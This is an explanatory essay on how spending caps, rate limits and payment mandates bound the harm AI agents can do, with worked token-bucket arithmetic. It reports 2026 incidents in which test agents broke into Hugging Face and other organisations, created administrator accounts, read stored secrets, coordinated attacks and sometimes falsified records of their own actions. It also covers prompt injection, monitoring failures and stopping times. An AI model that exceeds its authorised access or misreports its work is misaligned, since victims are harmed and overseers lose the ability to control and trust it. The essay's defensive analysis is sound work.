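# Spending caps, rate limits and resource budgets as bounds on the harm an AI agent can do

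## What a cap limits and how it is meant to bound harm

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Operators often set numerical limits on agents, such as dollars per day, actions per minute or hours per task. These limits control bills and server load, and some developers and auditors also use them to argue about safety. They reason that if an agent can pay out no more than $1,000, nobody can lose more than $1,000 through its payments, however the model behaves. This reasoning is sound for some kinds of damage, but for others it gives no figure for the possible harm.

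### Agents, tool calls and caps

Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* defines an agent as software that works out for itself which steps a task needs and carries them out with tools. A tool is any outside software the agent can use, such as a payment service, an e-mail account or a database, and a tool call is one request to it. Without tools, a language model can only produce text. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a programmer asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the agent gives a reply that contains no tool call.

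*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes an ordinary software process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. An engineer can inspect an ordinary program before it runs. An agent's plan does not exist until the agent is at work, so the engineer can inspect only the system that will produce it.

A cap is a numerical limit on what an agent may use or do, enforced by something outside the model. The meter is the component that keeps the count and compares it with the cap. A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it, while a soft limit only warns, slows the agent down or lets someone override it. A rate limit caps actions or amounts per unit of time, and a budget caps a total.

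Money is the most familiar thing to cap. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets customers connect agents to their trading accounts and set two dollar limits, one on any single order and one on all orders over a rolling 24 hours. Its servers refuse an order that would exceed either limit. A cap can also limit the number of calls. In the test-fixing case, a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A cap on actions per minute limits the agent's speed but not its total number of actions. A budget can also cover tokens, the small units of text by which providers measure and bill a language model's work. The sample code in Anthropic's *Task budgets* allots 64,000 tokens to one task. Running time is easy to limit from outside the agent, since a monitor can check the elapsed time before each action.

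The number of agents running at once matters because many agents can start helpers. If each of ten helpers has its own allowance of 30 calls a minute, together they can make 300 a minute. Anthropic closes this gap for spending by counting what helpers spend toward the budget of the agent that started them. Once that budget runs out, the agent can't start more helpers.

These caps apply only if someone sets them. In Anthropic's kit, the limits on turns and dollars both default to "No limit", and Coinbase customers have no spending limits unless they set them.

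A hypothetical purchasing agent keeps a company's workshop supplied. Its operator lets it spend up to $200 per purchase and $1,000 per day, make up to 30 tool calls a minute, and incur up to $20 a day in model charges. All four caps are hard limits. The agent may also e-mail suppliers and edit the company's orders database. E-mails and database edits have no cap of their own; they only count toward the 30 calls a minute.

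### Why anyone argues from caps

A claim about the most harm an agent can do fits naturally in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues think much of this AI work uses the name without the rigour. In their account, AI developers tend to call a system safe because tests at the end of development found nothing bad, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering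 decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many.

A cap is an engineering decision, so it suits that older tradition better than test results do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a "control argument", in which design or configuration keeps a system within its authorised capabilities, from an "intrinsic argument", which relies on the model's own behaviour, such as its refusals. An argument based on caps is a control argument.

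A spending cap is attractive because it applies regardless of why the agent went wrong. The model may make a mistake and order the wrong part forty times. Someone may hijack it with hostile text, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the agent may obey a sentence addressed to it on a supplier's web page. Foster traces this weakness to agents using the same machinery to interpret a stranger's e-mail and the owner's instructions, with no structural line between an observation and a command. The model, or the person using it, may also have bad aims. In all of these cases, the payment server still refuses any payment that would take the day's total over $1,000.

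The argument for caps is useful because it does not depend on predicting how an agent will behave. In experiments described in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), AI agents had tools that let them step outside their delegated task, and several models did so. The models that held back did so because the particular action looked harmful, not because it was outside their remit, and their restraint varied between model configurations. The paper concludes that enforcement has to sit below the model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that timeouts and fixed memory do not make an agent's behaviour verifiable, because a guardrail would still have to determine how a program behaves, and no method does this better than running the program. This result does not undermine the argument for caps, which concerns only how much damage could follow from any behaviour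 at all.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed blocking some actions entirely to bound an agent's "operational envelope", and making agents time out periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them. *Agent Safety is a Box*, published by Marc Brooker in January 2026, argues for a deterministic layer outside the agent that controls which tools it can call and with what values. If this layer allows only one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, he writes, one can "exactly reason" about the size of refunds without worrying about the latest prompt injection. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, and his sample policy, which permits refunds below 500, runs on an Amazon product, but the logic does not depend on the vendor.

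In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) go further and write that the process sandbox in one coding tool, a sealed-off environment for running code, "guarantees bounded damage". The sandbox is the first of the nested layers of containment they describe, which extend to API rate limits and budget caps. Whether the sandbox does guarantee this depends on several things that "bounded" doesn't specify.

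### The bound and its four premises

A harm channel is a route by which an agent's actions cause damage: payments, deletions, messages. Suppose a meter counts the units that pass through a channel, and the cap allows at most N units over some period. Suppose also that one unit can do at most h of damage, the harm per unit. Then the channel as a whole can do at most N × h. Add up all the metered channels, write U for whatever harm comes through channels that no meter counts, and the total harm H satisfies

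H ≤ N₁h₁ + N₂h₂ + … + Nₖhₖ + U

The right-hand side, when it has a value, is the maximum-harm figure. For the purchasing agent's payments, the unit is a dollar, the cap allows 1,000 of them a day, and the worst that can happen to each dollar is that it buys nothing. A day's payments can therefore lose the company at most $1,000. The $200 limit per purchase means a runaway agent needs at least five purchases to reach this total, but does not lower it.

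The inequality can be true without giving a reliable number. For the number to be reliable, the cap must hold, so that N is a real ceiling, and the period must end, so that N is finite. The harm per unit, h, must be finite and known. U must be zero or have its own bound, which nobody can establish without a complete count of the channels.

Whether a cap holds depends partly on where it is enforced. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, after acknowledging an instruction not to touch production. Nothing in the execution path enforced the freeze. An instruction in a prompt is not a cap, even if it gives an exact number. Coinbase gives its customers the same warning about telling an agent how much to spend on research data. The server caps each payment at 5 USDC, a dollar-linked digital currency, but does not enforce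 the customer's instruction as a limit for the session.

Even a cap in the right place can fail if its enforcement is defective. *Bounded Loops* describes a harness, the software that wraps an agent and controls its actions, and proves bounds on what a run could spend. After completing the proofs, the developers found a defect in their own enforcement, although everything an operator could inspect was correct. Only asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement would have exposed the defect, and they had not asked that before completing the proofs. This is a reason to be cautious about any maximum-harm figure that rests on a settings page.

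An agent can also slightly exceed a cap that works. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sorts limits by how fully an outside monitor can enforce them. It classes caps on calls, iterations and duration as fully enforceable, but caps on cost as only approximately enforceable, because the monitor adds up the bill after each action and cannot stop a single expensive call from overshooting. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order, which executes at the best price available, can cost more than the estimate that passed the check. A careful value for N is therefore the nominal cap plus the largest overshoot that one more action could cause. The purchasing agent's $1,000 figure assumes that the payment service counts the final price, including tax and delivery.

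A daily limit bounds total spending only if the number of days is also limited. A limit of $1,000 a day permits $7,000 in a week and, with no end date, any sum at all. In practice, the period ends with the stopping time, the time from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm, so the bound depends on detection and shutdown as well as the cap. Counters that reset cause the same problem less visibly. In Anthropic's kit, if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the software begins a new turn for it and restarts the count. This is sensible in a chat with a user, but it means that a per-task limit bounds the total only if someone also limits the number of tasks.

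The harm per unit is usually the hardest part of the bound to estimate. Dollars already measure financial loss, but a count of tool calls has to be converted into one. At 30 calls a minute, the purchasing agent can make 43,200 calls in a day, each of which could be an e-mail or a database edit. To convert that count into a loss, the operator has to multiply it by the damage the worst possible call could do. One e-mail could accept a year-long supply contract in the company's name, and one database command could erase the record of every open order. The operator has no figure for the damage in either case, and for some harms there may be no finite figure. The caps on payments do not help, because neither action spends any money at the time.

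Formal work on agents tends to assume this quantity. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers agents that delegate work to other agents, assigns each resource a "blast radius" score between 0 and 1. It gives every agent in the chain a ceiling and counts the budget already used by the agents above it against that ceiling. It then proves that the resources an agent can reach never exceed those the agent above it can reach, so an attacker who takes over an agent gets at most what that agent's scope and remaining budget allow. The proof is useful for tracking scope and budgets, but the scores come from a company's risk documents. If a company gives its orders database a score of 0.1 when losing it would close the business, the theorem still holds but the bound understates the possible harm.

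Harm can also come through channels that enforcement leaves open. In the experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, enforcement stopped agents from going outside their delegated scope, and in most of the tests this also prevented the harm. One channel remained open under both of the defences tested. An agent could misreport the severity of its own incident, which its permissions allowed, and this occasionally set back another agent's work. The paper warns defenders not to treat a violation rate of zero as full protection.

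In 2023, Shavit and colleagues described a related route, in which an agent that is not allowed to take an action uses e-mail, which it is allowed to send, to persuade a person to take the action instead. The purchasing agent could do this without scheming. It might ask a supplier for $30,000 of parts on credit, and the supplier would ship them and invoice the accounts department a month later. Or it might change a quantity in the orders database from 10 to 1,000, and a clerk would pay the resulting bill in good faith. The payment meter would read zero in both cases. The $1,000 figure is therefore correct for the agent's own payments, but the company would be wrong to quote it as the most the agent could cost it.

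An operator can shrink U by removing a tool, which is often easier than metering it. Coinbase gives agents no tool that withdraws money from a customer's account, apart from the small payments for data. But its spending limits do not cover orders that close an existing position or conversions from one asset to another, so anyone adding up the harm channels on such an account has to include those separately.

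### Worst case, expected loss and cost

A maximum-harm figure is a worst-case bound, and people confuse it with two other numbers. One is the expected loss, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) expresses expected harm as the product of three factors: the probability that the agent takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", or how widely people feel it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent wastes its whole $1,000 on one day in a thousand and nothing on other days. The expected loss is $1 a day, but the worst case for any one day is still $1,000.

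An insurer might reasonably care more about the $1 expected loss. But that figure depends on the one-in-a-thousand probability, which is a claim about the model and whoever might attack it, and the argument from caps was meant to avoid relying on such claims. Better monitoring or a better-behaved model can lower the expected loss without changing the worst case. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes the two. In its scheme, an agent earns wider permissions, up to a fixed ceiling, by producing evidence of good conduct. The paper states its deployable guarantee in terms of the ceiling alone, since an agent might produce the required evidence itself. The checks for wider permissions can still reduce expected exposure, but they tighten the worst case only if they require something the agent cannot bring about, such as a human countersignature.

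The other number is the agent's running cost. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) shows a spending cap on a single session of an Anthropic agent told to research a market until it is satisfied. With the cap at $0.10, the agent makes eleven tool calls and the session pauses at $0.12, because the platform checks the total between requests to the model and lets the last request finish. He then raises the cap to $5.00, and the agent completes its report for $1.83. This works well as a guard against surprise invoices. *Bounded Loops* calls a spending ceiling fixed before the run a "live commercial requirement" and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because of rising costs.

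But the meter in Avilla's demonstration counts model tokens at list price. Ten of the eleven calls were web searches. If they had been deletions, the meter would have recorded about the same twelve cents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses quotas on tokens, running time and calls as a defence against attacks that exhaust a system's resources. It concludes that existing defences of this kind reduce the impact but remain reactive and specific to the workload. Foster similarly objects that by the time a process is killed for exceeding its limit, the agent may already have done something irreversible.

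The purchasing agent's limit of $20 a day for model use is a cost control in this sense. It caps only the model provider's bill. It may also restrain the agent, since every e-mail it composes uses some of the $20, and it might run out long before it had made 43,200 calls. But a single database command takes only a few tokens to write, and $20 pays for many such commands.

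## Rate limits and the time it takes to stop an agent

A limit of $1,000 a day is incomplete until someone decides when a day begins. Engineers commonly choose between a fixed window, a rolling window and a token bucket. All three can be described as $1,000 a day, but over three days one may allow $3,000 of spending and another $4,000. The loss also depends on how quickly somebody stops the agent.

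### Three ways to count

A fixed-window limiter divides time into equal blocks, such as clock minutes or calendar days. It counts the calls in the current block, refuses any beyond the limit, and resets the count to zero when the next block starts. It only has to store one number, the current count.

A limit that counts calls in fixed blocks of time is weak at the boundary between blocks. Suppose the limit is 30 calls per clock minute and the agent has been idle since noon. It can make 30 calls in the last two seconds before 12:01 and, once the counter resets, 30 more in the next two seconds. That is 60 calls in about four seconds, although neither minute contains more than 30. Over a longer period, the most calls that can pass is the limit multiplied by the number of blocks the period touches, even briefly.

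To enforce a limit of 30 calls per minute, a rolling-window limiter counts the calls made in the last 60 seconds before each new call and refuses the new one if it would be the 31st. No 60-second period can then contain more than 30 calls, whenever it starts. The limiter has to store the time of every recent call or, for a spending limit, the time and amount of every recent payment. Coinbase's 24-hour spending limit is of this type.

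Some systems save memory by estimating. Zellic's *The rate limiter*, a note from a security audit of the lending protocol Suilend, describes a limit on outgoing funds that uses fixed windows. The limiter also counts an estimate of the funds that will leave in the rest of the window, based on the previous window's average rate. If a limiter on the agent's calls subtracted such an estimate from its limit of 30, it would refuse almost every call just after a busy minute, when the estimate would be another 30 calls. But the estimate shrinks as the minute passes, and two seconds before the end it is down to one call. The agent could then make 29 calls, so the estimate prevents the four-second burst but still allows 59 calls in just under a minute, nearly twice the limit.

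A token bucket limits the rate of calls by requiring each call to use one token (a permit, not a model token). The bucket gains r tokens per unit of time, up to a maximum of b. If it is empty, a call has to wait or fail.

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives an example with data packets on a network. The bucket starts full with four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, and a packet arrives every millisecond. The first five packets pass, using one token each. By the time the sixth arrives, five milliseconds after the first, the bucket has gained only one and two-thirds tokens. It now holds two-thirds of a token, less than the one the packet needs to pass.

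In any period of length T, a token bucket lets through at most b + rT calls, because each call uses one token, the bucket holds at most b tokens when the period starts, and at most rT more arrive during it. The chapter proves the same bound for a bucket that starts full by showing that, until the bucket overflows, the tokens left plus the tokens used, minus the tokens added, always equal b.

An agent cannot save up a quiet month's unused allowance and use it all at once, because the bucket never holds more than b. The bound requires the limiter to delay or drop the excess. The chapter also describes marking a packet as over the limit and sending it anyway. With this soft limit, b + rT no longer caps what gets through.

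The b in the formula lets a client exceed the rate at first, which can surprise people who read only the rate. Fortinet's *Calculation and regulation of packet rates*, from a manual for the company's network equipment, tabulates a client's transfers under a limit of 50 kilobits per second. The client transfers almost 100 kilobits in the first second and almost 200 in the first three, so its measured speed starts at nearly twice the limit and slowly approaches it. In the same way, a bucket that holds 30 calls and gains 30 a minute can let the purchasing agent make 60 calls in its first minute.

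### From a daily limit to a total loss

Suppose the purchasing agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the company stops it at 6 p.m. on Monday, a stopping time of 72 hours. Suppose also that the agent had bought nothing earlier that Friday and then wastes as much money as its limit allows.

A rolling 24-hour limit caps the loss at $3,000, because the 72 hours divide into three 24-hour periods with at most $1,000 in each. A calendar-day limit allows $4,000, because the same 72 hours touch four dates. The agent can spend $1,000 on Friday evening, $1,000 on each day of the weekend and $1,000 on Monday before 6 p.m. A bucket that holds $1,000 and refills at $1,000 a day also allows $4,000, because the agent can empty it on Friday evening and then spend another $3,000 as it refills.

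| Limit of $1,000 a day | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling 24-hour window | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Calendar day | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $31,000 |
| Token bucket holding $1,000 | $1,042 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $31,000 |

The rolling window has the lowest figures, but they depend on exact timing. Money spent in the first minute leaves the window 24 hours later, so the agent can spend another $1,000 at hours 24, 48 and 72. If the company stops it one minute after hour 72, the loss can be $4,000. Under the token bucket, an extra minute adds only about 70 cents to the possible loss. An operator who doesn't know the stopping time to the minute should add one more day's limit to the rolling figure.

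A smaller bucket reduces the initial burst. If it holds $200 and still refills at $1,000 a day, the most the agent can spend in 72 hours falls from $4,000 to $3,200. But the agent then has to wait almost five hours between two $200 purchases, which may be awkward when a machine needs several parts at once. Engineers can also put two buckets in sequence, as the textbook chapter does, with one to limit the peak rate and a larger, slower one to limit the average.

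Over three days, the initial burst adds very little to the number of calls a rate limit allows. A bucket that holds 30 calls and refills at 30 a minute allows 129,630 calls in 72 hours, and only 30 of them come from the burst. The rest depend on the refill rate and how long the agent keeps running.

A rate limit bounds harm only if the stopping time is also bounded, because b + rT keeps growing with T. An operator can also start from the loss the company could bear and calculate how soon the agent must be stopped. To keep the loss under the token bucket to $2,500, the company has to stop the agent within 36 hours, because the agent can spend $1,000 at once and another $1,500 over that day and a half. If the company could bear only $800, no stopping time would be short enough, since the agent can spend more than that in its first minute.

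### How long stopping took in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models taking cybersecurity tests reached external systems they had no permission to enter. These incidents give some idea of how long it takes to stop an agent in practice. The models ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a purchasing agent would misbehave, but they better indicate how long well-resourced companies take to notice that an agent has gone wrong.

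The larger incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, its agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. The last recovered action came just under 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, according to Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face gives the interval as "roughly two and a half days" in a passage reproduced by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

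OpenAI played no part in ending the intrusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, a date the records support. Many of the agents' runs had already ended around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why. The 58 hours therefore depended partly on Hugging Face's response and partly on whatever ended those runs.

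Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the company's own systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the test runs. On July 20 they found evidence connecting their agents to Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

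These dates give different stopping times for different victims. Hugging Face was exposed for about 58 hours. OpenAI's own systems, and any outside system the agents could reach, were exposed for more than eleven and a half days, from the first internet access on July 8 until responders began to intervene on July 19. On the last of those days, the agents were still extending their access inside OpenAI. At the purchasing agent's rate, the token bucket would allow a loss of about $3,400 in 58 hours and about $12,700 in the longer period.

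Stopping the agents also took more than one step. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI reported that the models in the same family were shut down by July 23, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29. A cautious operator would measure stopping time up to the last step needed to prevent further harm, which may come well after the first attempt to intervene.

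Hugging Face's 58 hours exclude the week between the end of the break-in on July 13 and OpenAI's discovery of it on July 20, because the agents no longer had access. Late discovery can still add to the harm, since some damage continues after an agent stops. OpenAI, which was running the agents, also could not have ended the break-in because it did not yet know about it.

In Anthropic's case the gap between harm and discovery was much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic began looking on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by July 24 and sent notices to the organisations on July 27. Its review of 141,006 test runs found six that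 were involved. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The post does not give the length of the six runs, and a run may have finished months before anyone examined it, so the period from April to July should not be read as the stopping time of a single run. The unintended internet access that made the incidents possible went unnoticed for at least 84 days, counting from the last day of April, and a new run during that time could also have caused harm. If an operator's limits reset with each task, total harm depends on how long it takes someone to correct the underlying fault.

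The shortest time on record comes from one of Anthropic's incidents. The model published a harmful software package, and the public registry's own security systems removed it about an hour later, after it had run on 15 real systems. In another incident, the model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, and neither ending depended on Anthropic noticing the problem.

### Whether monitoring shortens the stopping time

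Better monitoring should reduce these times, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face have promised it. But OpenAI's existing monitoring did raise alarms. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a tool alerted staff to unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline that day, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

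Staff did act on the July 19 alert, but took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's systems. An agent limited to 30 calls a minute could make about 10,000 calls in that time.

OpenAI's new procedure sets much shorter targets. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages people at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end test runs automatically when nobody answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder in that incident had moved through the company's systems over a weekend.

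If OpenAI's staff use the full 30 minutes at each stage, an hour passes between the monitor flagging a problem and the pause. In an hour, a bucket of 30 calls that refills at 30 a minute would let through 1,830 calls, compared with 129,630 in 72 hours. The purchasing agent's dollar loss falls by a smaller proportion, from $4,000 to $1,042, because the agent can spend the first $1,000 before anyone can respond.

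But the hour starts only when a monitor notices something. OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for, and the METR investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not assess its planned fixes. The investigation did find that an agent had falsified the record of its own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, although every instance seen was small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. These two statements are hard to reconcile, which matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to detect an agent quickly.

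Monitoring therefore shortens the expected stopping time more reliably than the worst case. A person can dismiss an alert, as happened in June, and if an alarm never sounds, the stopping time has no limit. The maximum is firmer if the agent's access expires automatically, as in the periodic time-outs that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment access ends after 24 hours unless a member of staff renews it. Under the token bucket, the agent can then lose at most $2,000 before someone has to decide whether to renew its access. If nobody is at work on Saturday, the agent stops buying parts, which is inconvenient but safe. The maximum holds only if the agent cannot renew its own access, and it resets whenever someone renews that access without checking what the agent has bought.

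### Harm below the limit

An agent that works slowly may never reach a rate limit. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, spread over roughly four and a half days. They averaged 2.7 a minute, less than a tenth of what the purchasing agent is allowed. The pace was uneven, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes most of the work as falling on a single day. Even if all of it had, the average would have been only about 12 actions a minute. The true number may be higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. A limit of 30 a minute on the whole group might have interrupted some short bursts, but these figures are no evidence that it would have prevented the intrusion.

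Separate limits for each agent would have been weaker still. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If those 700 had split the recovered actions equally, each would have taken about 25 actions. An agent limited to 30 calls a minute could have finished its share in one minute.

When agents have separate buckets, their bursts add up as well as their rates. According to the textbook chapter, N senders can together reach N times the burst of one, but only if they all burst at once. Agents that communicate can coordinate this. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. An operator with many agents is therefore safer with one shared limit than with many separate ones, because the agents may all burst at the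 same time.

The b + rT bound also holds for slow harm, because by any given date an agent that wastes $100 a day has cost less than one that wastes $1,000 a day could have. But the slower agent is likely to run for longer, because its payments are never refused. An agent that spends as fast as it can will exhaust its allowance within minutes, and the refused payments give the company a reason to investigate. If nobody notices the slow agent for 50 days, it will have cost $5,000, more than the fast agent that the company stopped after 72 hours. A stopping time measured on fast, easily noticed failures is therefore too short to use for slow ones.

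A lower rate limit helps only to a degree. Halving the average pace at Hugging Face would have required limiting the whole group to about 1.4 actions a minute, which would have slowed legitimate work done at the original pace just as much. No practical rate limit would stop the purchasing agent from sending the one e-mail that commits the company to a year-long contract.

For payments, the company can also set a limit on total spending that does not refill. Suppose the agent may spend $5,000 before a member of staff has to authorise more. An agent that wastes $1,000 a day would reach the limit in five days, and one that wastes $100 a day would reach it in 50. The loss is at most $5,000 in either case, even if nobody notices it. Legitimate purchases also count toward the limit, so a busy workshop would need frequent renewals. Each renewal permits another $5,000 of losses, and a member of staff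 who sees 50 days of small, plausible orders may well approve it.

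## Spending limits and the loss they leave possible

Financial loss is the easiest kind of harm to cap because spending and loss are both measured in dollars, and each dollar paid is at worst a dollar lost. A bank, a card network or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) can also refuse a payment without the agent's cooperation. But a spending limit caps the money an agent moves, which can differ from the money its owner loses. For example, a company loses nothing when an agent moves $1 million between two of its sound accounts.

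### Limits per transaction, period, payee and task

The purchasing agent's limit of $200 per purchase keeps it from buying a $9,000 lathe by mistake, but the total possible loss still depends on the daily limit of $1,000 and how long it takes to stop the agent.

Suppose the company also allows at most $300 a day to any one supplier and approves eight suppliers. If one of them is fraudulent, it can collect only $300 a day. The eight limits add up to $2,400, so the daily limit of $1,000 still sets the overall maximum. If there were no daily limit and the agent could approve new suppliers itself, the per-supplier limits would not cap total spending.

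A per-task limit covers one job, such as $150 to replace a broken valve, so the number of tasks needs a limit too.

An approved-payee list may also reduce how much the company loses per dollar misspent. A regular supplier might take back $1,000 of wrong parts for a 20% restocking fee, so the company would lose only $200. The company probably couldn't recover a payment to a stranger's account. But it can count the supplier loss as $200 in a maximum-harm figure only if a contract guarantees the refund, because the supplier could otherwise refuse it.

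### How agent payment schemes carry the limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release of version 0.2 to April 28, 2026. This version added support for purchases an agent completes while the user is away. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. In August 2026 the published version was still 0.2, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* leaves further standardisation to two FIDO working groups. AP2's documents are therefore good evidence of which limits a user can express, but not of how well payment companies enforce them.

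AP2 puts the user's limits in mandates, which are digitally signed statements that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a user who will be away. The user first approves an open mandate, which states limits but no particular purchase, on a screen that no language model controls. The agent then shops alone, and when it finds something suitable, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. It sends both mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details. The provider checks the purchase against the limits and releases a payment credential if the purchase complies. These checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to handle its messages.

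For a card payment, the credential may be a token that replaces the card number. The credential provider can show the mandate to the card network and receive a token with a restricted scope. The merchant's payment processor must then check that the purchase falls within that scope. If the network and the processor both enforce the scope, an agent that handles only the token can do much less harm than one that knows the card number.

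AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of constraint. They include a range for the amount of one payment, a list of allowed payees, a window of dates, a link to one shopping task, and a total budget across repeated payments. In the sample mandates, the user allows up to $200 at one merchant for one hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase.

The purchasing agent's rules would fit this format. Each morning, a manager could sign a mandate that allows payments to the eight suppliers of up to $200 per payment, has a budget of $1,000, and expires that evening. An AP2 budget does not refill, so the agent could pay out at most $1,000 before a person had to sign again. Without a budget, the total depends on how often the agent may use the mandate. For example, twelve monthly payments of up to $200 could total $2,400.

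The budget works only if the company checking it keeps a running total. AP2 requires that company to add up all earlier payments under the mandate and refuse any payment that would push the total over the maximum. If two companies approved payments under the same mandate, each would need to know what the other had approved.

The rule against using a single-purchase mandate twice is weaker, because AP2 addresses it to the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. If a credential provider checked only the amount and the payee, an agent with a $200 mandate could make two purchases of $199. The limit holds only if the provider itself refuses the second purchase.

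A mistake in units could also make a limit far too high. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The budget's definition does not specify dollars or cents, and its example is 1000.00. A company that read 20,000 as dollars when the user meant cents would turn a $200 limit into a $20,000 one.

Some payment providers offer standing permissions to spend from an account or digital wallet. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes a beta version of such a scheme, with one set of caps for each payee and another for the agent's total spending in a given period. The scheme subtracts both completed and scheduled payments from the budget, so an agent that has spent $400 of a $1,000 limit and scheduled another $500 has $100 left.

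Dakota also corrected a flaw in how customers changed their limits. Customers used to have to cancel a mandate and create another, which started with a full budget. An agent that had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit could then spend the whole new limit in the same month. Now customers can amend the mandate, and the earlier spending still counts. If the limit rises to $20,000, that agent has $11,000 left for the month.

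### Spark's Liquidity Layer

Spark's Liquidity Layer comes closest to a spending limit that holds no matter what the operator does. Spark is a decentralised-finance protocol, which means that smart contracts hold and invest its funds. The Liquidity Layer moves money between lending markets and other approved venues on six blockchain networks. Spark says the layer has run without fault since November 2024. A planning program outside the blockchain decides when to move money. Spark does not describe this program as an AI agent, but an agent in its place would face the same limits.

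Spark calls the account that the program controls the relayer, and its developer documents assume that an attacker may take it over completely.

A contract separate from the relayer holds the money. The relayer can only trigger a fixed set of operations in a controller contract, such as a deposit in an approved lending market. The code for these operations must keep value inside Spark's system of contracts. Before a deposit, the controller looks up the rate limit for that market. If Spark's governing body has never set one, the limit is zero and the deposit fails, whereas a missing limit in Anthropic's kit or on a Coinbase account leaves spending unlimited. Another account, the freezer, can stop the relayer in an emergency.

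The contract calculates how much the relayer may move at any moment as

available amount = min(slope × elapsed time + last amount, maximum)

The slope is the refill rate, the elapsed time runs from the last update, and the last amount is what remained at that update. After each move, the controller subtracts the amount moved and resets the elapsed time to zero. This is a token bucket that counts units of currency instead of calls, so the b + rT bound applies.

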